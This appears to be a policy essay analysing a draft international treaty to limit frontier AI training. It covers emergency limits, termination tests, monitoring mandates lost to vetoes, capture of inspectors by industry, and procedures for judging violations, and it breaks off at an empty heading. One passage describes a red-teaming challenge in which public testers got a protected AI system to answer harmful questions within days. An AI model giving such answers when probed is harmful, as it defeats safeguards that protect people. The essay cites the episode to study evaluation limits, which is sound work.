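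> The Director-General may make an emergency change only to tighten a limit. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council has approved it, and no member of the Council may veto it during that time. For twelve months after a change lapses, the Director-General may not repeat it, or make another with substantially the same effect, unless she presents evidence that was not available when she made the first. Emergency changes may not keep any limit tightened for more than sixty days in any twelve months.

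The words "substantially the same effect" would stop her from moving the threshold to 1.1 × 10^21 and calling it a new order. Somebody outside the secretariat would have to judge what counts as the same effect. But if the danger were real and one founder refused to accept it, the clause would let the tighter limit lapse after a month or two while the danger continued.

### What would end the whole regime

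Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the termination clauses of comparable agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None defined a condition for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose, and most dealt mainly with states that wanted to leave early. The MIRI draft follows this pattern. The omission matters more for AI than for germ weapons because many people want the benefits of better AI, while few want germ weapons back.

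Scher and colleagues list conditions that "may" justify lifting the restrictions in the discussion before the treaty's articles. These are a field of alignment research (work on giving AI systems safe goals) with years of success, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. None of these conditions are in the treaty text, and the list does not specify whose consensus would count.

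Finke weighs possible tests by how well they track the real danger and how easily states can agree that a test has been met. These tend to conflict. A fixed date is beyond dispute but unrelated to the danger. A period without AI accidents is also fairly easy to observe, but it shows little about what would happen once the limits were gone, and someone who wanted to keep the treaty could cause an accident. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments that disagreed would resent being bound by its judgment.

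Even a narrow technical test can mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which people tried to make a protected AI system give harmful answers to ten test questions. After a cumulative 3,000 hours, nobody had succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty set to expire when a system passed such a test would have ended after the first result, even though that result depended on how hard the testers had tried.

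Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice of test. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. The new organisation is a good idea, but the deadline would reward a government that expected to win a renewed race, since it could reject every proposed condition and wait. Finke also points out that developers who expected the limits to end could spend the final years preparing, and that lobbyists could target a known expiry date. The charter could keep the organisation and its five-year deadline for proposing a test, but leave the limits in force until the parties agreed on one.

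The test would also have to apply to increases in the training threshold, because raising the threshold far enough has the same effect as ending the treaty, and the MIRI draft gives the other parties no vote on these increases.

### Monitors that lost their mandates

The Security Council often gives a monitoring body a one-year mandate and renews it each year. The table shows renewals that a permanent member vetoed.

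| Body and date of vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What replaced it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syria investigators, 24 October 2017 | 11 | 2 | 2 | |
| Syria investigators, 16 November 2017 | 11 | 2 | 2 | |
| Syria investigators, 17 November 2017 (thirty days only) | 12 | 2 | 1 | An OPCW team, authorised in June 2018 |
| North Korea panel, 28 March 2024 | 13 | 1 | 1 | A team run by 11 governments, from October 2024 |
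| Iran panel, 17 September 2026 | 11 | 2 | 2 | Nothing yet; the United States proposes a multilateral panel |

The UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW in 2015 to establish who had used chemical weapons in Syria, because the OPCW's existing mission could determine only whether someone had used them. In October 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed a renewal of the mandate two days before the investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia called their methods unsound, partly because they had not visited the town. It vetoed two more drafts in November, the second of which was a Japanese proposal to extend the mandate for thirty days while talks continued.

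The work of identifying those responsible for chemical attacks resumed only because another institution could take it over. In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let OPCW staff identify the perpetrators, and no state had a veto. The new team published its first findings in April 2020, almost two and a half years after the old mandate ended. An AI authority would have no other institution to take over its work.

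The North Korea panel had reported on breaches of UN sanctions since 2009. According to Kenyon's critical commentary *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (2026), its last report documented violations by Russia itself. Russia cast the only vote against renewing the panel and argued that the council should review the sanctions every year. The sanctions have no end date, so they remain in force without the panel. The United States, Japan, South Korea and eight other governments set up their own monitoring team, which issued its first report in May 2025. All its members are on the same side of the dispute, so Moscow can dismiss its findings more easily than those of a UN-appointed panel.

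Renewal has become riskier as relations between the great powers have worsened. Vetoes defeated seven draft Security Council resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986 (Security Council Report, *In Hindsight*, 2026). If an AI inspectorate needed renewal each year, a founding state could close it with a veto just after inspectors found that state's secret site.

### The reversed veto in the Iran nuclear deal

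In 2015 the negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal wanted to lift UN sanctions without giving Russia or China the power to stop their return. Under Resolution 2231, any state in the deal could notify the council that it believed another was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the council voted to continue the relief, so a veto by any permanent member would let the sanctions return instead of blocking them. Galbraith thought the clause was lawful, "though with little room to spare" because a single state's belief could trigger it.

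The clause proved hard to use. The United States tried in 2020, two years after it had left the deal, and most council members said it no longer had the right to do so. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause. On 19 September the council rejected a draft that would have kept the relief, and a week later it rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month extension by nine votes to four, with two abstentions (Global Issues' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025)). The sanctions returned on 27 September. If the Europeans had waited three more weeks, the resolution would have expired and the relief would have become permanent.

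Neither draft came close to the nine votes it needed, so nobody had to use the reversed veto. But the clause still decided the outcome, because without it the Europeans would have had to propose new sanctions, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

The UN sanctions on Iran returned without a working monitor. China and Russia maintain that the resolution has expired and the sanctions with it. The committee that oversees the sanctions has had no chair, and by April 2026 the two countries had rejected the experts proposed for its panel, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In September they vetoed the panel's renewal (Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)). Russia cannot repeal the sanctions, but the United States could not stop it from blocking the panel that monitored them. Britain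 told the General Assembly that the sanctions remain fully in force although the panel will no longer operate. The United States now wants an independent, multilateral panel outside the council's control. An AI charter can avoid leaving limits without a monitor by making the inspectorate last as long as the limits it checks.

The charter could also include a return clause for relaxed limits. If the council raised the training threshold, either founder could restore the old one on thirty days' notice by submitting evidence of new danger. Each founder would then risk less by agreeing to an increase. Restoring the old threshold would not recall models that developers had trained in the meantime, so increases would have to be small. The clause should not be available to parties that have left the treaty.

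### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty gained and lost in 1995

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required its members to decide by majority after twenty-five years whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The decision gave members leverage, and because letting the treaty lapse was not an option, there was little risk of losing it by accident.

The nuclear powers wanted to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Indonesia and other states without nuclear weapons preferred renewable terms, which would let them keep pressing for disarmament. In May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, as part of a package that included stronger reviews, a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and support for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. States signed a test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has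 never come into force, and the Middle East still has no such zone. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

When members extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, the states without nuclear weapons gave up a deadline and received promises they could not enforce. But a second 25-year term would have ended in 2020, when the nuclear powers were already at odds, and members would have had to renegotiate the treaty. In an AI treaty, the parties outside the council would be in the weaker position, and they would do better to ask for a recurring vote on extension than to trade that vote away in a single decision.

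### A separate period for each power

The charter could set the length of each period according to the harm a mistaken lapse would cause. The table assumes the enlarged council of 15, which decides by double majority.

| Power | Period | If the council cannot agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on the largest runs, with the inspectors who enforce it | No end date; all parties vote every six years on whether the ending test is met | It continues |
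| Research bans, interviews and workplace auditors | Three years | They continue for six months, once, and then lapse |
| Pause on a class of training runs | Thirty days, renewable only on new evidence | It lapses |
| Emergency tightening of a limit | Thirty days, with no reissue for a year except on new evidence | It lapses |

The charter could require both a two-thirds vote of the parties and the council's agreement to end the ban. Any founder could then stop the parties from ending it, but the founders could not end it on their own. The six-month extension should be automatic, because Russia vetoed even the thirty-day extension that Japan proposed for Syria. The research powers should also expire in different years, so that a founder could not bargain over all of them at one meeting.

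The second row is the weakest part of the scheme. Monitoring people needs an end date because it is the part of the treaty most open to abuse, but the limits on hardware depend on that monitoring. If a founder let the research ban lapse and algorithms improved again at their old rate, then within three years a developer could match a model at today's prohibited level with a training run that needed only approval. The authority could respond by lowering its thresholds, but the same founder could veto that too.

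## Keeping inspectors independent of the AI industry

A permanent training limit will not protect people if the inspectors who apply it come to share the companies' views. States can influence the authority through votes and dues. Companies would have neither under a treaty, but they have the people, data and tools that inspectors need, and can use these to win favours without breaking any rule.

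### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts industry influence on policymakers as regulatory capture only if the resulting policy goes against the public interest. By this definition, a developer that persuades the authority to correct a mistaken FLOP count has not captured it. The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. The experts interviewed for the paper named 14 different goals for regulating AI. If the authority's charter allowed action only after capture was proven, the action would probably come too late, so the charter has to regulate the relationships that make capture likely.

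The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 theory began the modern study of regulatory capture, expected established companies to want strict rules that kept out new competitors. Most experts in the interview study feared instead that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Both could happen under the MIRI draft. A large developer might press for an exemption for its own medical model and for a list of approved training techniques that included its methods but not a rival's.

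Groups outside the AI industry would also press the authority. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, notes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. It expects pressure from professions and industries that AI threatens, including education, healthcare, law and the media. Some of these groups would want the authority to refuse exemptions. Conflict-of-interest rules should therefore cover money from any interested group, including campaigners for the treaty.

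### How companies gain influence over inspectors

The simplest way for AI companies to capture inspectors is through their greater knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, most of whom work for the firms. In 9 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, experts described companies withholding or selecting information to shape policy. A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to arguing with the military using the military's own statistics.

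An inspector reviewing a declared training run would usually need the developer's staff to explain an odd result. She may also depend on the industry's tools, for instance if she uses the chip designer's software to measure how busy the chips are.

Companies can also influence the standards that inspectors apply. The secretariat would maintain the list of approved techniques, but developers would know first which new techniques were worth adding. Researchers and organisations could ask the secretariat to change the boundary of restricted research. Many requests would be reasonable, such as a hospital asking whether its project was legal. But if companies with large legal teams filed most of the requests, the boundary would gradually move in their favour, even if each decision was sound.

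A third kind of influence comes from staff moving between the regulator and the industry, which critics call the revolving door. An inspector may be lenient towards a former employer or a company she hopes will hire her next. The experts Wei and colleagues consulted disagreed about how much this already mattered in AI. One expected the problem to grow because most leading experts have ties to industry, and compared the situation with the early nuclear industry of the 1950s.

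The last way inspectors can lose their independence is through sympathy, even without any self-interest. People who share an office and a profession with those they inspect tend to adopt their view of what is reasonable. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Columbia professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of banks. One person he interviewed reported seeing regulatory capture within three weeks of supervisors arriving on site. The MIRI draft would place auditors inside former AI companies, possibly for as long as the research ban lasted.

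### Finding 500 people who know the work

If the authority wanted 500 people with experience at a leading AI company, it would need one in ten of the 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimate work at such companies. Their estimate is rough. They added up the published contributor lists for six models, which came to 2,708 names, and then allowed for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little to be counted this way.

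The Chinese half would be harder to fill than the American half. The three Chinese models in the count, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, have 544 listed contributors in total. Recruiting 250 people from Chinese developers would mean hiring the equivalent of almost half of them, though the three lists leave out other Chinese companies. The authority also could not expect to hire the few hundred people whom Scher and colleagues consider critical to the most advanced AI.

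Pay differences make recruitment harder. The main pay scale of the US civil service stops just below $200,000 a year, while AI laboratories have offered a few sought-after researchers packages worth many millions. Employing 500 specialists would cost $100 million a year at $200,000 each, and $500 million at $1 million each, which is roughly the IAEA's entire regular budget.

The treaty would change this market by banning much of the work these people do. Scher and colleagues expect that some experts may lose their jobs, and suggest offering incentives as well as penalties to keep them out of restricted research. Hiring them as inspectors would be one such incentive, and the authority might not have to match 2026 salaries. But it would then employ many people who could resume their old careers if the limits were relaxed, and some would still own shares in their former companies.

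An authority that failed to recruit enough specialists would be tempted to let the companies' own engineers do part of the checking, as aviation regulators in the United States have long done.

### Boeing and delegated safety work

Congress requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to run a programme under which manufacturers' employees do some of the work of certifying aircraft. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Before both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

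The Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation Committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for about 18 months, holding five hearings and reviewing about 600,000 pages of documents (Fortune, 2020). The staff concluded that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing had also concealed a test in which one of its pilots found the result of an MCAS failure "catastrophic". According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the staff also found that Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had left the agency unaware of important safety information.

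The Transportation Department's inspector general separately found that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS, as Claims Journal (2020) reported. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. Part of the failure was therefore deception, which even a fully independent inspector might have missed. The evidence that Boeing swayed FAA managers is weaker, because it rests more heavily on the committee majority's reading of the documents.

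In a 2016 Boeing survey of the delegated employees, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020). The employees could see the problem from inside the company, but Boeing controlled their careers.

Boeing replied that it had learned hard lessons from the accidents and its own mistakes, and the FAA promised improvements. Congress tightened the programme in a 2020 law but did not abolish it. In 2021, the Senate Commerce Committee published whistleblowers' accounts that FAA oversight offices were still understaffed and that undue pressure remained a risk. An expert panel created by the law made 53 recommendations in February 2024, 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA accepted them all, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

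Delegation helps because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than any official, but it becomes dangerous when the regulator has too few experts to check their work. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, complained that the 737 MAX "was compliant and not safe", as Good Morning America reported. If an AI developer's own staff had designed and run the tests, an inspector could likewise confirm that the company had used only approved techniques and still miss a dangerous result. Article IV of the MIRI draft does not stop the inspectors who approve a run from relying on the company's measurements.

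### The seabed regulator and a mining company

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. It is a closer parallel to the proposed AI authority than the FAA is, because it is an independent treaty body with a specialised subject and only a few companies seeking its approval. Critics accuse it of favouring one of these companies, the Canadian firm DeepGreen Metals, now The Metals Company.

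The best-documented complaint is that the authority's secretary-general, Michael Lodge, appeared in a promotional video while DeepGreen was courting investors. Los Angeles Times' *A gold rush in the deep sea raises questions about the authority* (2022) describes him walking on a ship and speaking of the need to mine the ocean floor. The authority did not dispute that he had appeared. In Los Angeles Times' *Statements provided by attorney for International Seabed Authority* (2022), its lawyer said that its mandate includes promoting seabed activity as well as regulating it, and that the authority is independent of the United Nations, so UN rules "do not apply". The drafters of an AI charter should account for this, since a new treaty body would not inherit the UN's ethics rules either.

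The second complaint is about access to mining sites. The seabed treaty reserves some areas for developing countries, but a company can apply to use them if such a country sponsors it. *Secret data, tiny islands and a quest for treasure* (2022), a *New York Times* investigation by Lipton, reported that the agency had given the company access to prized sites in areas meant to benefit poor countries. Sponsorship deals with Nauru, Tonga and Kiribati made this access formally possible. The dispute is mainly about whether the agency helped the company and whether the three states will gain much.

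Governments also complained about how Lodge treated them. In March 2023 a German official, Franziska Brantner, wrote that he had presented his own interpretation of the rules to delegates as if it were the legal framework for their decision. Lodge called the allegations "bold and unsubstantiated" and said he wanted decisions based on the best available science, according to Common Dreams. Islands Business' *Leader of International Seabed Mining Agency admonished by diplomats* (2023) reported further complaints that he had challenged members of the agency's 36-seat governing council.

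Kiribati nominated Lodge for a third term in 2024. Its ambassador, Teburoro Tito, said that Britain had nominated Lodge twice and does not support anyone for a third term, as PINA, a Pacific news association, reported. During the campaign, people involved alleged payments to secure votes, misuse of agency funds and a job offer meant to influence a candidate, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Fight over seabed agency leadership turns nasty* (2024). In August the members voted by secret ballot to replace him with Leticia Carvalho of Brazil (Society of Environmental Journalists (2024)). The vote did not settle whether the allegations were true.

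In the well-documented conduct, a regulator's head publicly endorsed an applicant's business and later accepted a nomination from a state that stood to gain from it. None of this was a bribe. The authority's charter could ban such endorsements outright. Nominations like this one are harder to prevent, because almost every state that might nominate a director-general has AI companies or wants them. Limiting the director-general to a single term would at least remove the need to campaign for renewal.

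The company sought to bypass the treaty even though its regulator was sympathetic. In 2025, after an executive order by President Trump, an American subsidiary applied to mine in international waters under US law instead. Other governments denounced the application (Inside Climate News' *Nations Denounce Deep Sea Mining Company’s Bid to Exploit Metals*, 2025).

### What has already happened in AI

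Governments already rely on people from AI companies to test AI. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, moved the other way and joined Anthropic in 2025. There is no public evidence that either move affected a test, and the British institute could hardly have done its work without people like Irving.

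Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), searched 100 news articles for signs of corporate influence on AI policy. They found ten high-profile moves between government and industry, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, the official still had a stake in a company while in office. These figures do not show how common such moves are, and the researchers do not claim that they do. Six of the ten cases came from 25 articles chosen because they concerned regulatory capture, and only four came from 75 Reuters articles found by a systematic search. Two researchers labelled each article separately, and they agreed fully on only 21 of the 100 before settling their differences.

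Evaluators outside government depend on companies for money or access. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems, which many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, does not accept payment from companies for its evaluations. This protects it from one kind of pressure, but companies still control whether it can test a model before release, when testing starts and what it sees. In April 2025 METR noted that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time.

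In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, September 2026). Embedding could solve the access problem, since an evaluator inside the company can follow a model from the start of its training. But it also creates the conditions Beim described at the New York Fed.

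The White House accord signed later that month is weaker on this point. Its signatories "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. A former official of the US committee on foreign investment criticised this wording in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2026), noting that the companies used the word "will" only when they promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The firmest commitment in the document therefore has the companies write the standards. An external auditor who works to those standards, and whose client can replace her, would have little reason to ask whether they were good enough.

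### What each safeguard costs

The MIRI draft has no conflict-of-interest rules in its articles on the secretariat or on inspections and audits of companies. Such rules would probably go into staff regulations, but the basic ones belong in the charter because the secretariat would otherwise write its own rules.

A two-year cooling-off period, during which former inspectors could not work for a regulated company, would make it less tempting for inspectors to please a future employer. If 500 specialists each stayed five years, 100 would leave every year and 200 would be serving out the ban at any time. Those 200 and the 500 still in post would make up 14% of the estimated talent pool. Paying former inspectors in full during the ban would add 40% to the salary bill, while paying them nothing would deter most applicants. A shorter ban for junior staff and half pay for everyone else would be a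 reasonable compromise. The parties would also have to make the ban enforceable in their own courts, since the authority would have little power over former staff.

A similar ban before joining would shut out the very people the authority needs, so new staff should face disclosure and recusal instead.

**Disclosure and recusal.** Inspectors can easily declare past employers, shares and job offers, but most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that transparency alone would restrain industry. One said that government ethics offices often know too little about AI jobs to judge a conflict of interest. The authority's ethics staff would need to include some AI specialists.

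Recusal takes more thought. An engineer who left OpenAI for the authority should not inspect OpenAI for some years. She also has a possible motive to obstruct its competitors, but if she had to stay away from them too, she could not inspect any leading developer. A workable clause might read:

> For three years after joining, a staff member may not take part in any decision about an organisation that employed or paid them in the preceding five years. They may advise on a decision about a direct competitor of that organisation, but may not give the authority's approval.

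An inspector barred from signing approvals because of ties to the AI industry could still do most of the technical work, but the authority would need enough people without such ties to sign them.

**Divestment.** Inspectors should not own shares or options in companies whose value depends on the limits the inspectors enforce. Selling can be slow and expensive, especially when the company is private or the sale triggers a large tax bill. US law lets federal officials who must sell to avoid conflicts of interest postpone capital gains tax, and the parties could grant the same relief. Some candidates would still have to give up unvested options, which could be worth more than several years of the authority's pay. A blind trust is a poor substitute for selling, because the inspector would know which shares she had put in it.

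Rotating inspectors every two years limits how close they grow to their hosts, but each new team must spend months learning how a site works. Rotation also conflicts with the limits on what inspectors may learn, because it exposes a site's secrets to more people. At a site that needs ten inspectors, fifty people would see those secrets over a decade instead of ten. The authority could keep a small technical group at each site for longer and rotate only the inspectors who sign approvals.

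An authority with its own computers could check a company's claims instead of trusting them. A cluster of 16 H100s could rerun 1% of a 10^23 FLOP training run in about 17 and a half hours, if the model fit on it. The machines are cheap compared with hiring people who can interpret the results. The inspected company should not choose which 1% the authority reruns. Code or data that has to stay on site would need testing there, on equipment the authority controls.

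Under the MIRI draft, governments already fund the authority's regular budget, which removes the most obvious source of company pressure. But companies can also help in ways that never appear in a budget, such as by lending engineers, giving free computing time or paying for staff posts. In the United States, technology companies have helped to pay for technical staff in congressional offices, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought such experts sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. The charter should bar the authority from accepting any such help, even though member states would then have to pay more. If they refused, a compulsory levy on declared computing capacity would be safer than fees for individual inspections, provided that the authority could neither waive it nor raise it for one company.

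**Pairing inspectors by career.** The draft pairs American and Chinese inspectors, which protects against favouring a national company, but both might come from the industry, hope to return to it and gain from looser limits. The authority could also pair inspectors by career, so that one had built AI models and the other came from nuclear inspection, financial auditing or a university. Giving each of the 500 specialists such a partner at all times would double the size of the inspectorate. Requiring pairs only for approvals, exemptions and changes to the list of techniques would cost much less. The partner from outside the industry would not always follow the technical argument, but she could insist that her colleague explain in writing why the company was right.

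## Deciding whether a state has broken the treaty

Even an inspector with no ties to a government or company can misread the evidence. A data centre's power use may jump because somebody is training a forbidden model there, or because the cooling has failed. Somebody has to decide which it was before other states impose sanctions or use force. The charter has to specify who decides, how sure they must be and how long they may take.

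### From an odd reading to a penalty

Suppose India is a party, and one of its declared data centres is permitted only to run finished models. The power meters there record a pattern that looks like training. The secretariat's monitoring staff should handle this alert on their own at first, checking the meters for faults and comparing the readings with the site's other sensors. If they still can't explain the pattern, the secretariat should ask India for clarification in confidence. India would probably treat the same question from Pakistan or China as an accusation.

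The operator might reply that it was stress-testing new chips and send logs to show it. Most cases would probably end there. If the logs did not match the meter, inspectors would visit. They already have routine access to declared sites, so they would need a challenge inspection only for a suspected undeclared site.

The inspectors would then write a technical report giving their measurements, the innocent explanations they had tested and their remaining doubts. They should not rule on whether India broke the treaty, because people who have spent a week looking for a violation are inclined to see one. A small panel of technical assessors who took no part in the inspection should decide instead. The authority could choose them by lot, as it would the judges who hear charges against the director-general, and exclude nationals of the accused and accusing states.

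India would receive the draft report and could correct it, call its own engineers as witnesses or ask for another test. The panel would then state which facts it considered proven and how confident it was in each. Only then could the governing council decide whether those facts amounted to a breach and what should follow, and neither India nor its accuser would vote. The treaty's parties would carry out any penalty, since the authority would have no police or army.

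The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives an accused state a chance to answer the inspectors. The state sees the draft report within 20 days of a challenge inspection, and its comments go to the other governments with the final report, which is due within 30 days of the inspection.

### The procedure in the MIRI draft

Article XI of the MIRI draft sets out a much faster process. Any party may raise a concern about another, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining party may take it to the council, which can ask the secretariat for documents or hold closed technical sessions. If the council finds a violation, it can respond with measures ranging from extra monitoring to recommending protective action.

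Scher and colleagues adapted this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification. They cut the time to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they suggest even that may be too long. They hope rulings will come soon enough that worried parties will wait for them before taking protective action.

The concern about delay is reasonable. An accused state has five days to provide clarification and 24 hours to grant access to a suspected site, or six days in total. In that time, a hidden site with 2,000 H100s running at full speed could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the prohibited level. But the deadlines apply only to the accused state. The council could take months to act on a complaint, and it need not ask for a technical report. The accused state may explain itself before the inspection but has no right to respond to the inspectors' findings.

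The draft also lets a state vote on its own complaint. The United States could accuse Brazil, supply the intelligence against it and then vote on whether Brazil had broken the treaty. Brazil would have some protection, because both the inspected and the requesting party must approve the inspectors, but a guilty state could reject everyone proposed. The draft tells the secretariat to maintain lists of approved inspectors, which would prevent this only if each party had to accept a minimum number in advance.

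A more serious omission is the standard of proof, which is how certain a decision-maker must be before acting. The draft requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection and "credible evidence" for protective action by a party, but it defines neither phrase. As written, it requires about as much proof for a government to bomb a data centre as for the council to inspect one.

Article II further reduces what an accuser must prove. It presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the training limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. If a Brazilian university trained a weather model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP without approval, the presumption would apply. Article XII permits protective action against activities aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser would have to prove only that the run took place. The presumption serves a purpose, since outsiders can rarely prove what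 a laboratory intends, and any action must still be necessary and proportionate. But the text gives the university no way to rebut the presumption.

A state that takes protective action must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It does not have to publish its evidence or show it to the council. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation and not to retaliate. The hardware may already have been destroyed by the time the council reviews the action.

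The draft also gives the council the same list of responses whether a party has hidden a training run or punished a whistleblower. A War on the Rocks article describes a narrower agreement in which the United States and China decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what will follow. That would leave less room for bargaining when a friend or rival is accused. Breaches should be defined by things inspectors can count, such as unregistered chips or calculations beyond an approved total. Rost points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas a test can show that an AI system has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A breach that depended on whether a project "materially advances" towards superintelligence would be very hard to prove or refute.

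### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the authority monitors 5,000 sites and five of them are cheating. Its monitor catches 90% of cheats and raises a false alarm at 1% of honest sites. On average, the five cheats would set off 4.5 alarms and the 4,995 honest sites about 50, so only about 8% of the alarms would be real. An official who knew only that the monitor is right about 99% of honest sites might take each alarm as proof, and so accuse about eleven innocent operators for every guilty one.

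False alarms will outnumber real ones whenever cheating is much rarer than the monitor's mistakes. For example, if the authority ran the check every three months, it would have about 200 false alarms a year, though these numbers are invented because no such monitor exists. That is a good reason to keep the early steps confidential.

Suppose inspectors then apply a second test to the 54 sites, equally accurate and independent of the first. Independence here means that an honest site that failed the first test is no more likely than any other honest site to fail the second. About four of the cheating sites would fail again, but only one in a hundred of the honest sites would, which is half a site on average. About 89% of the sites that failed both tests would be cheating.

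Before any test, the odds that a given site is cheating are 5 to 4,995, or 1 to 999. Each independent failed test multiplies those odds by 90, because a cheating site is 90 times as likely to fail as an honest one. The odds are therefore about 1 to 11 after one failure, 8 to 1 after two, and 730 to 1 after three.

If a site must also fail a second test, 19% of cheats escape instead of 10%, because a cheat has two chances to pass. The authority should therefore keep watching sites that fail only once.

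The second test helps less the more often it repeats the first test's mistakes, and it adds nothing if it repeats all of them, however many officials sign the result. For example, an honest site running an unusual scientific simulation might appear to be training a model, both to a power meter and to a device that reads traffic between chips. If half the honest sites that failed the first test also failed the second, about 25 of them would remain alongside the four cheats. The chance that any one of these sites was cheating would be 14% instead of 89%. Even if only a tenth of the false alarms were repeated, it would be 45%.

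Independent evidence has to come from sources that fail for different reasons. A power reading, a rerun of part of the declared job and an engineer's testimony would together make a much stronger case than three kinds of power reading. Seismic stations that no single government controls provide this kind of cross-check for nuclear tests.

The result also depends heavily on how many sites are cheating, which nobody will know. If 50 of the 5,000 sites were cheating, the first alarm would be right about 48% of the time. If only one was, it would be right less than 2% of the time. A government that distrusts its rival will assume a high number and read every alarm as confirmation. The assessors should state their own assumption in each report, so that the accused state can challenge it.

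### The case against Iraq, 2002–2003

A dispute over evidence of this kind ended in the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. UN inspectors had returned to the country in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites by the time they left in March 2003, days before the invasion. On 5 February 2003, Colin Powell told the Security Council that the American case consisted of "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence", but the inspectors had found little to support it.

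| What Washington or London claimed | What UN inspectors reported before the war | What emerged afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium | The tubes appeared to be for ordinary rockets | Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme after 1991 |
| Iraq had sought uranium in Africa | Documents about a deal with Niger were forgeries | American investigators found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991 |
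| Mobile laboratories were making germ weapons | Inspections had found no evidence of them | The main source admitted in 2011 that he had lied |
| Iraq held at least 100 tons of chemical agent | Inspectors had found a few empty munitions | Iraq had destroyed its stockpile in 1991, leaving only old remnants |

A British inquiry in 2004 defended the claim about African uranium, saying that it rested on other intelligence besides the forged documents. The claim about mobile laboratories is the clearest example of evidence that was not independent. Powell cited four human sources, but nearly all the detail came from one, an Iraqi defector in Germany code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question properly. US military intelligence had already labelled another of the four a fabricator, but the warning did not reach the people who prepared the speech. Listeners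 in the Security Council had no way to find out that the claim rested on little more than one source.

The inspectors found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles flew further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq began destroying them under supervision. Iraq also could not account for chemical and biological material from before 1991, although the Security Council had made this Iraq's responsibility. For example, Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the council in February 2003 that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He said that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but that he could not rule it out.

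An AI inspectorate would often face the problem Hans Blix faced in Iraq. If sales records showed that a country had bought 3,000 chips and inspectors could find only 2,400, the other 600 might be training a secret model, or they might be broken, resold or wrongly recorded. Failing to account for chips can itself be a breach, and a charter could set penalties for it. The mistake in 2003 was to treat a gap in the records as proof of an active weapons programme. Blix said on 7 March that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

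### Standards of proof in use

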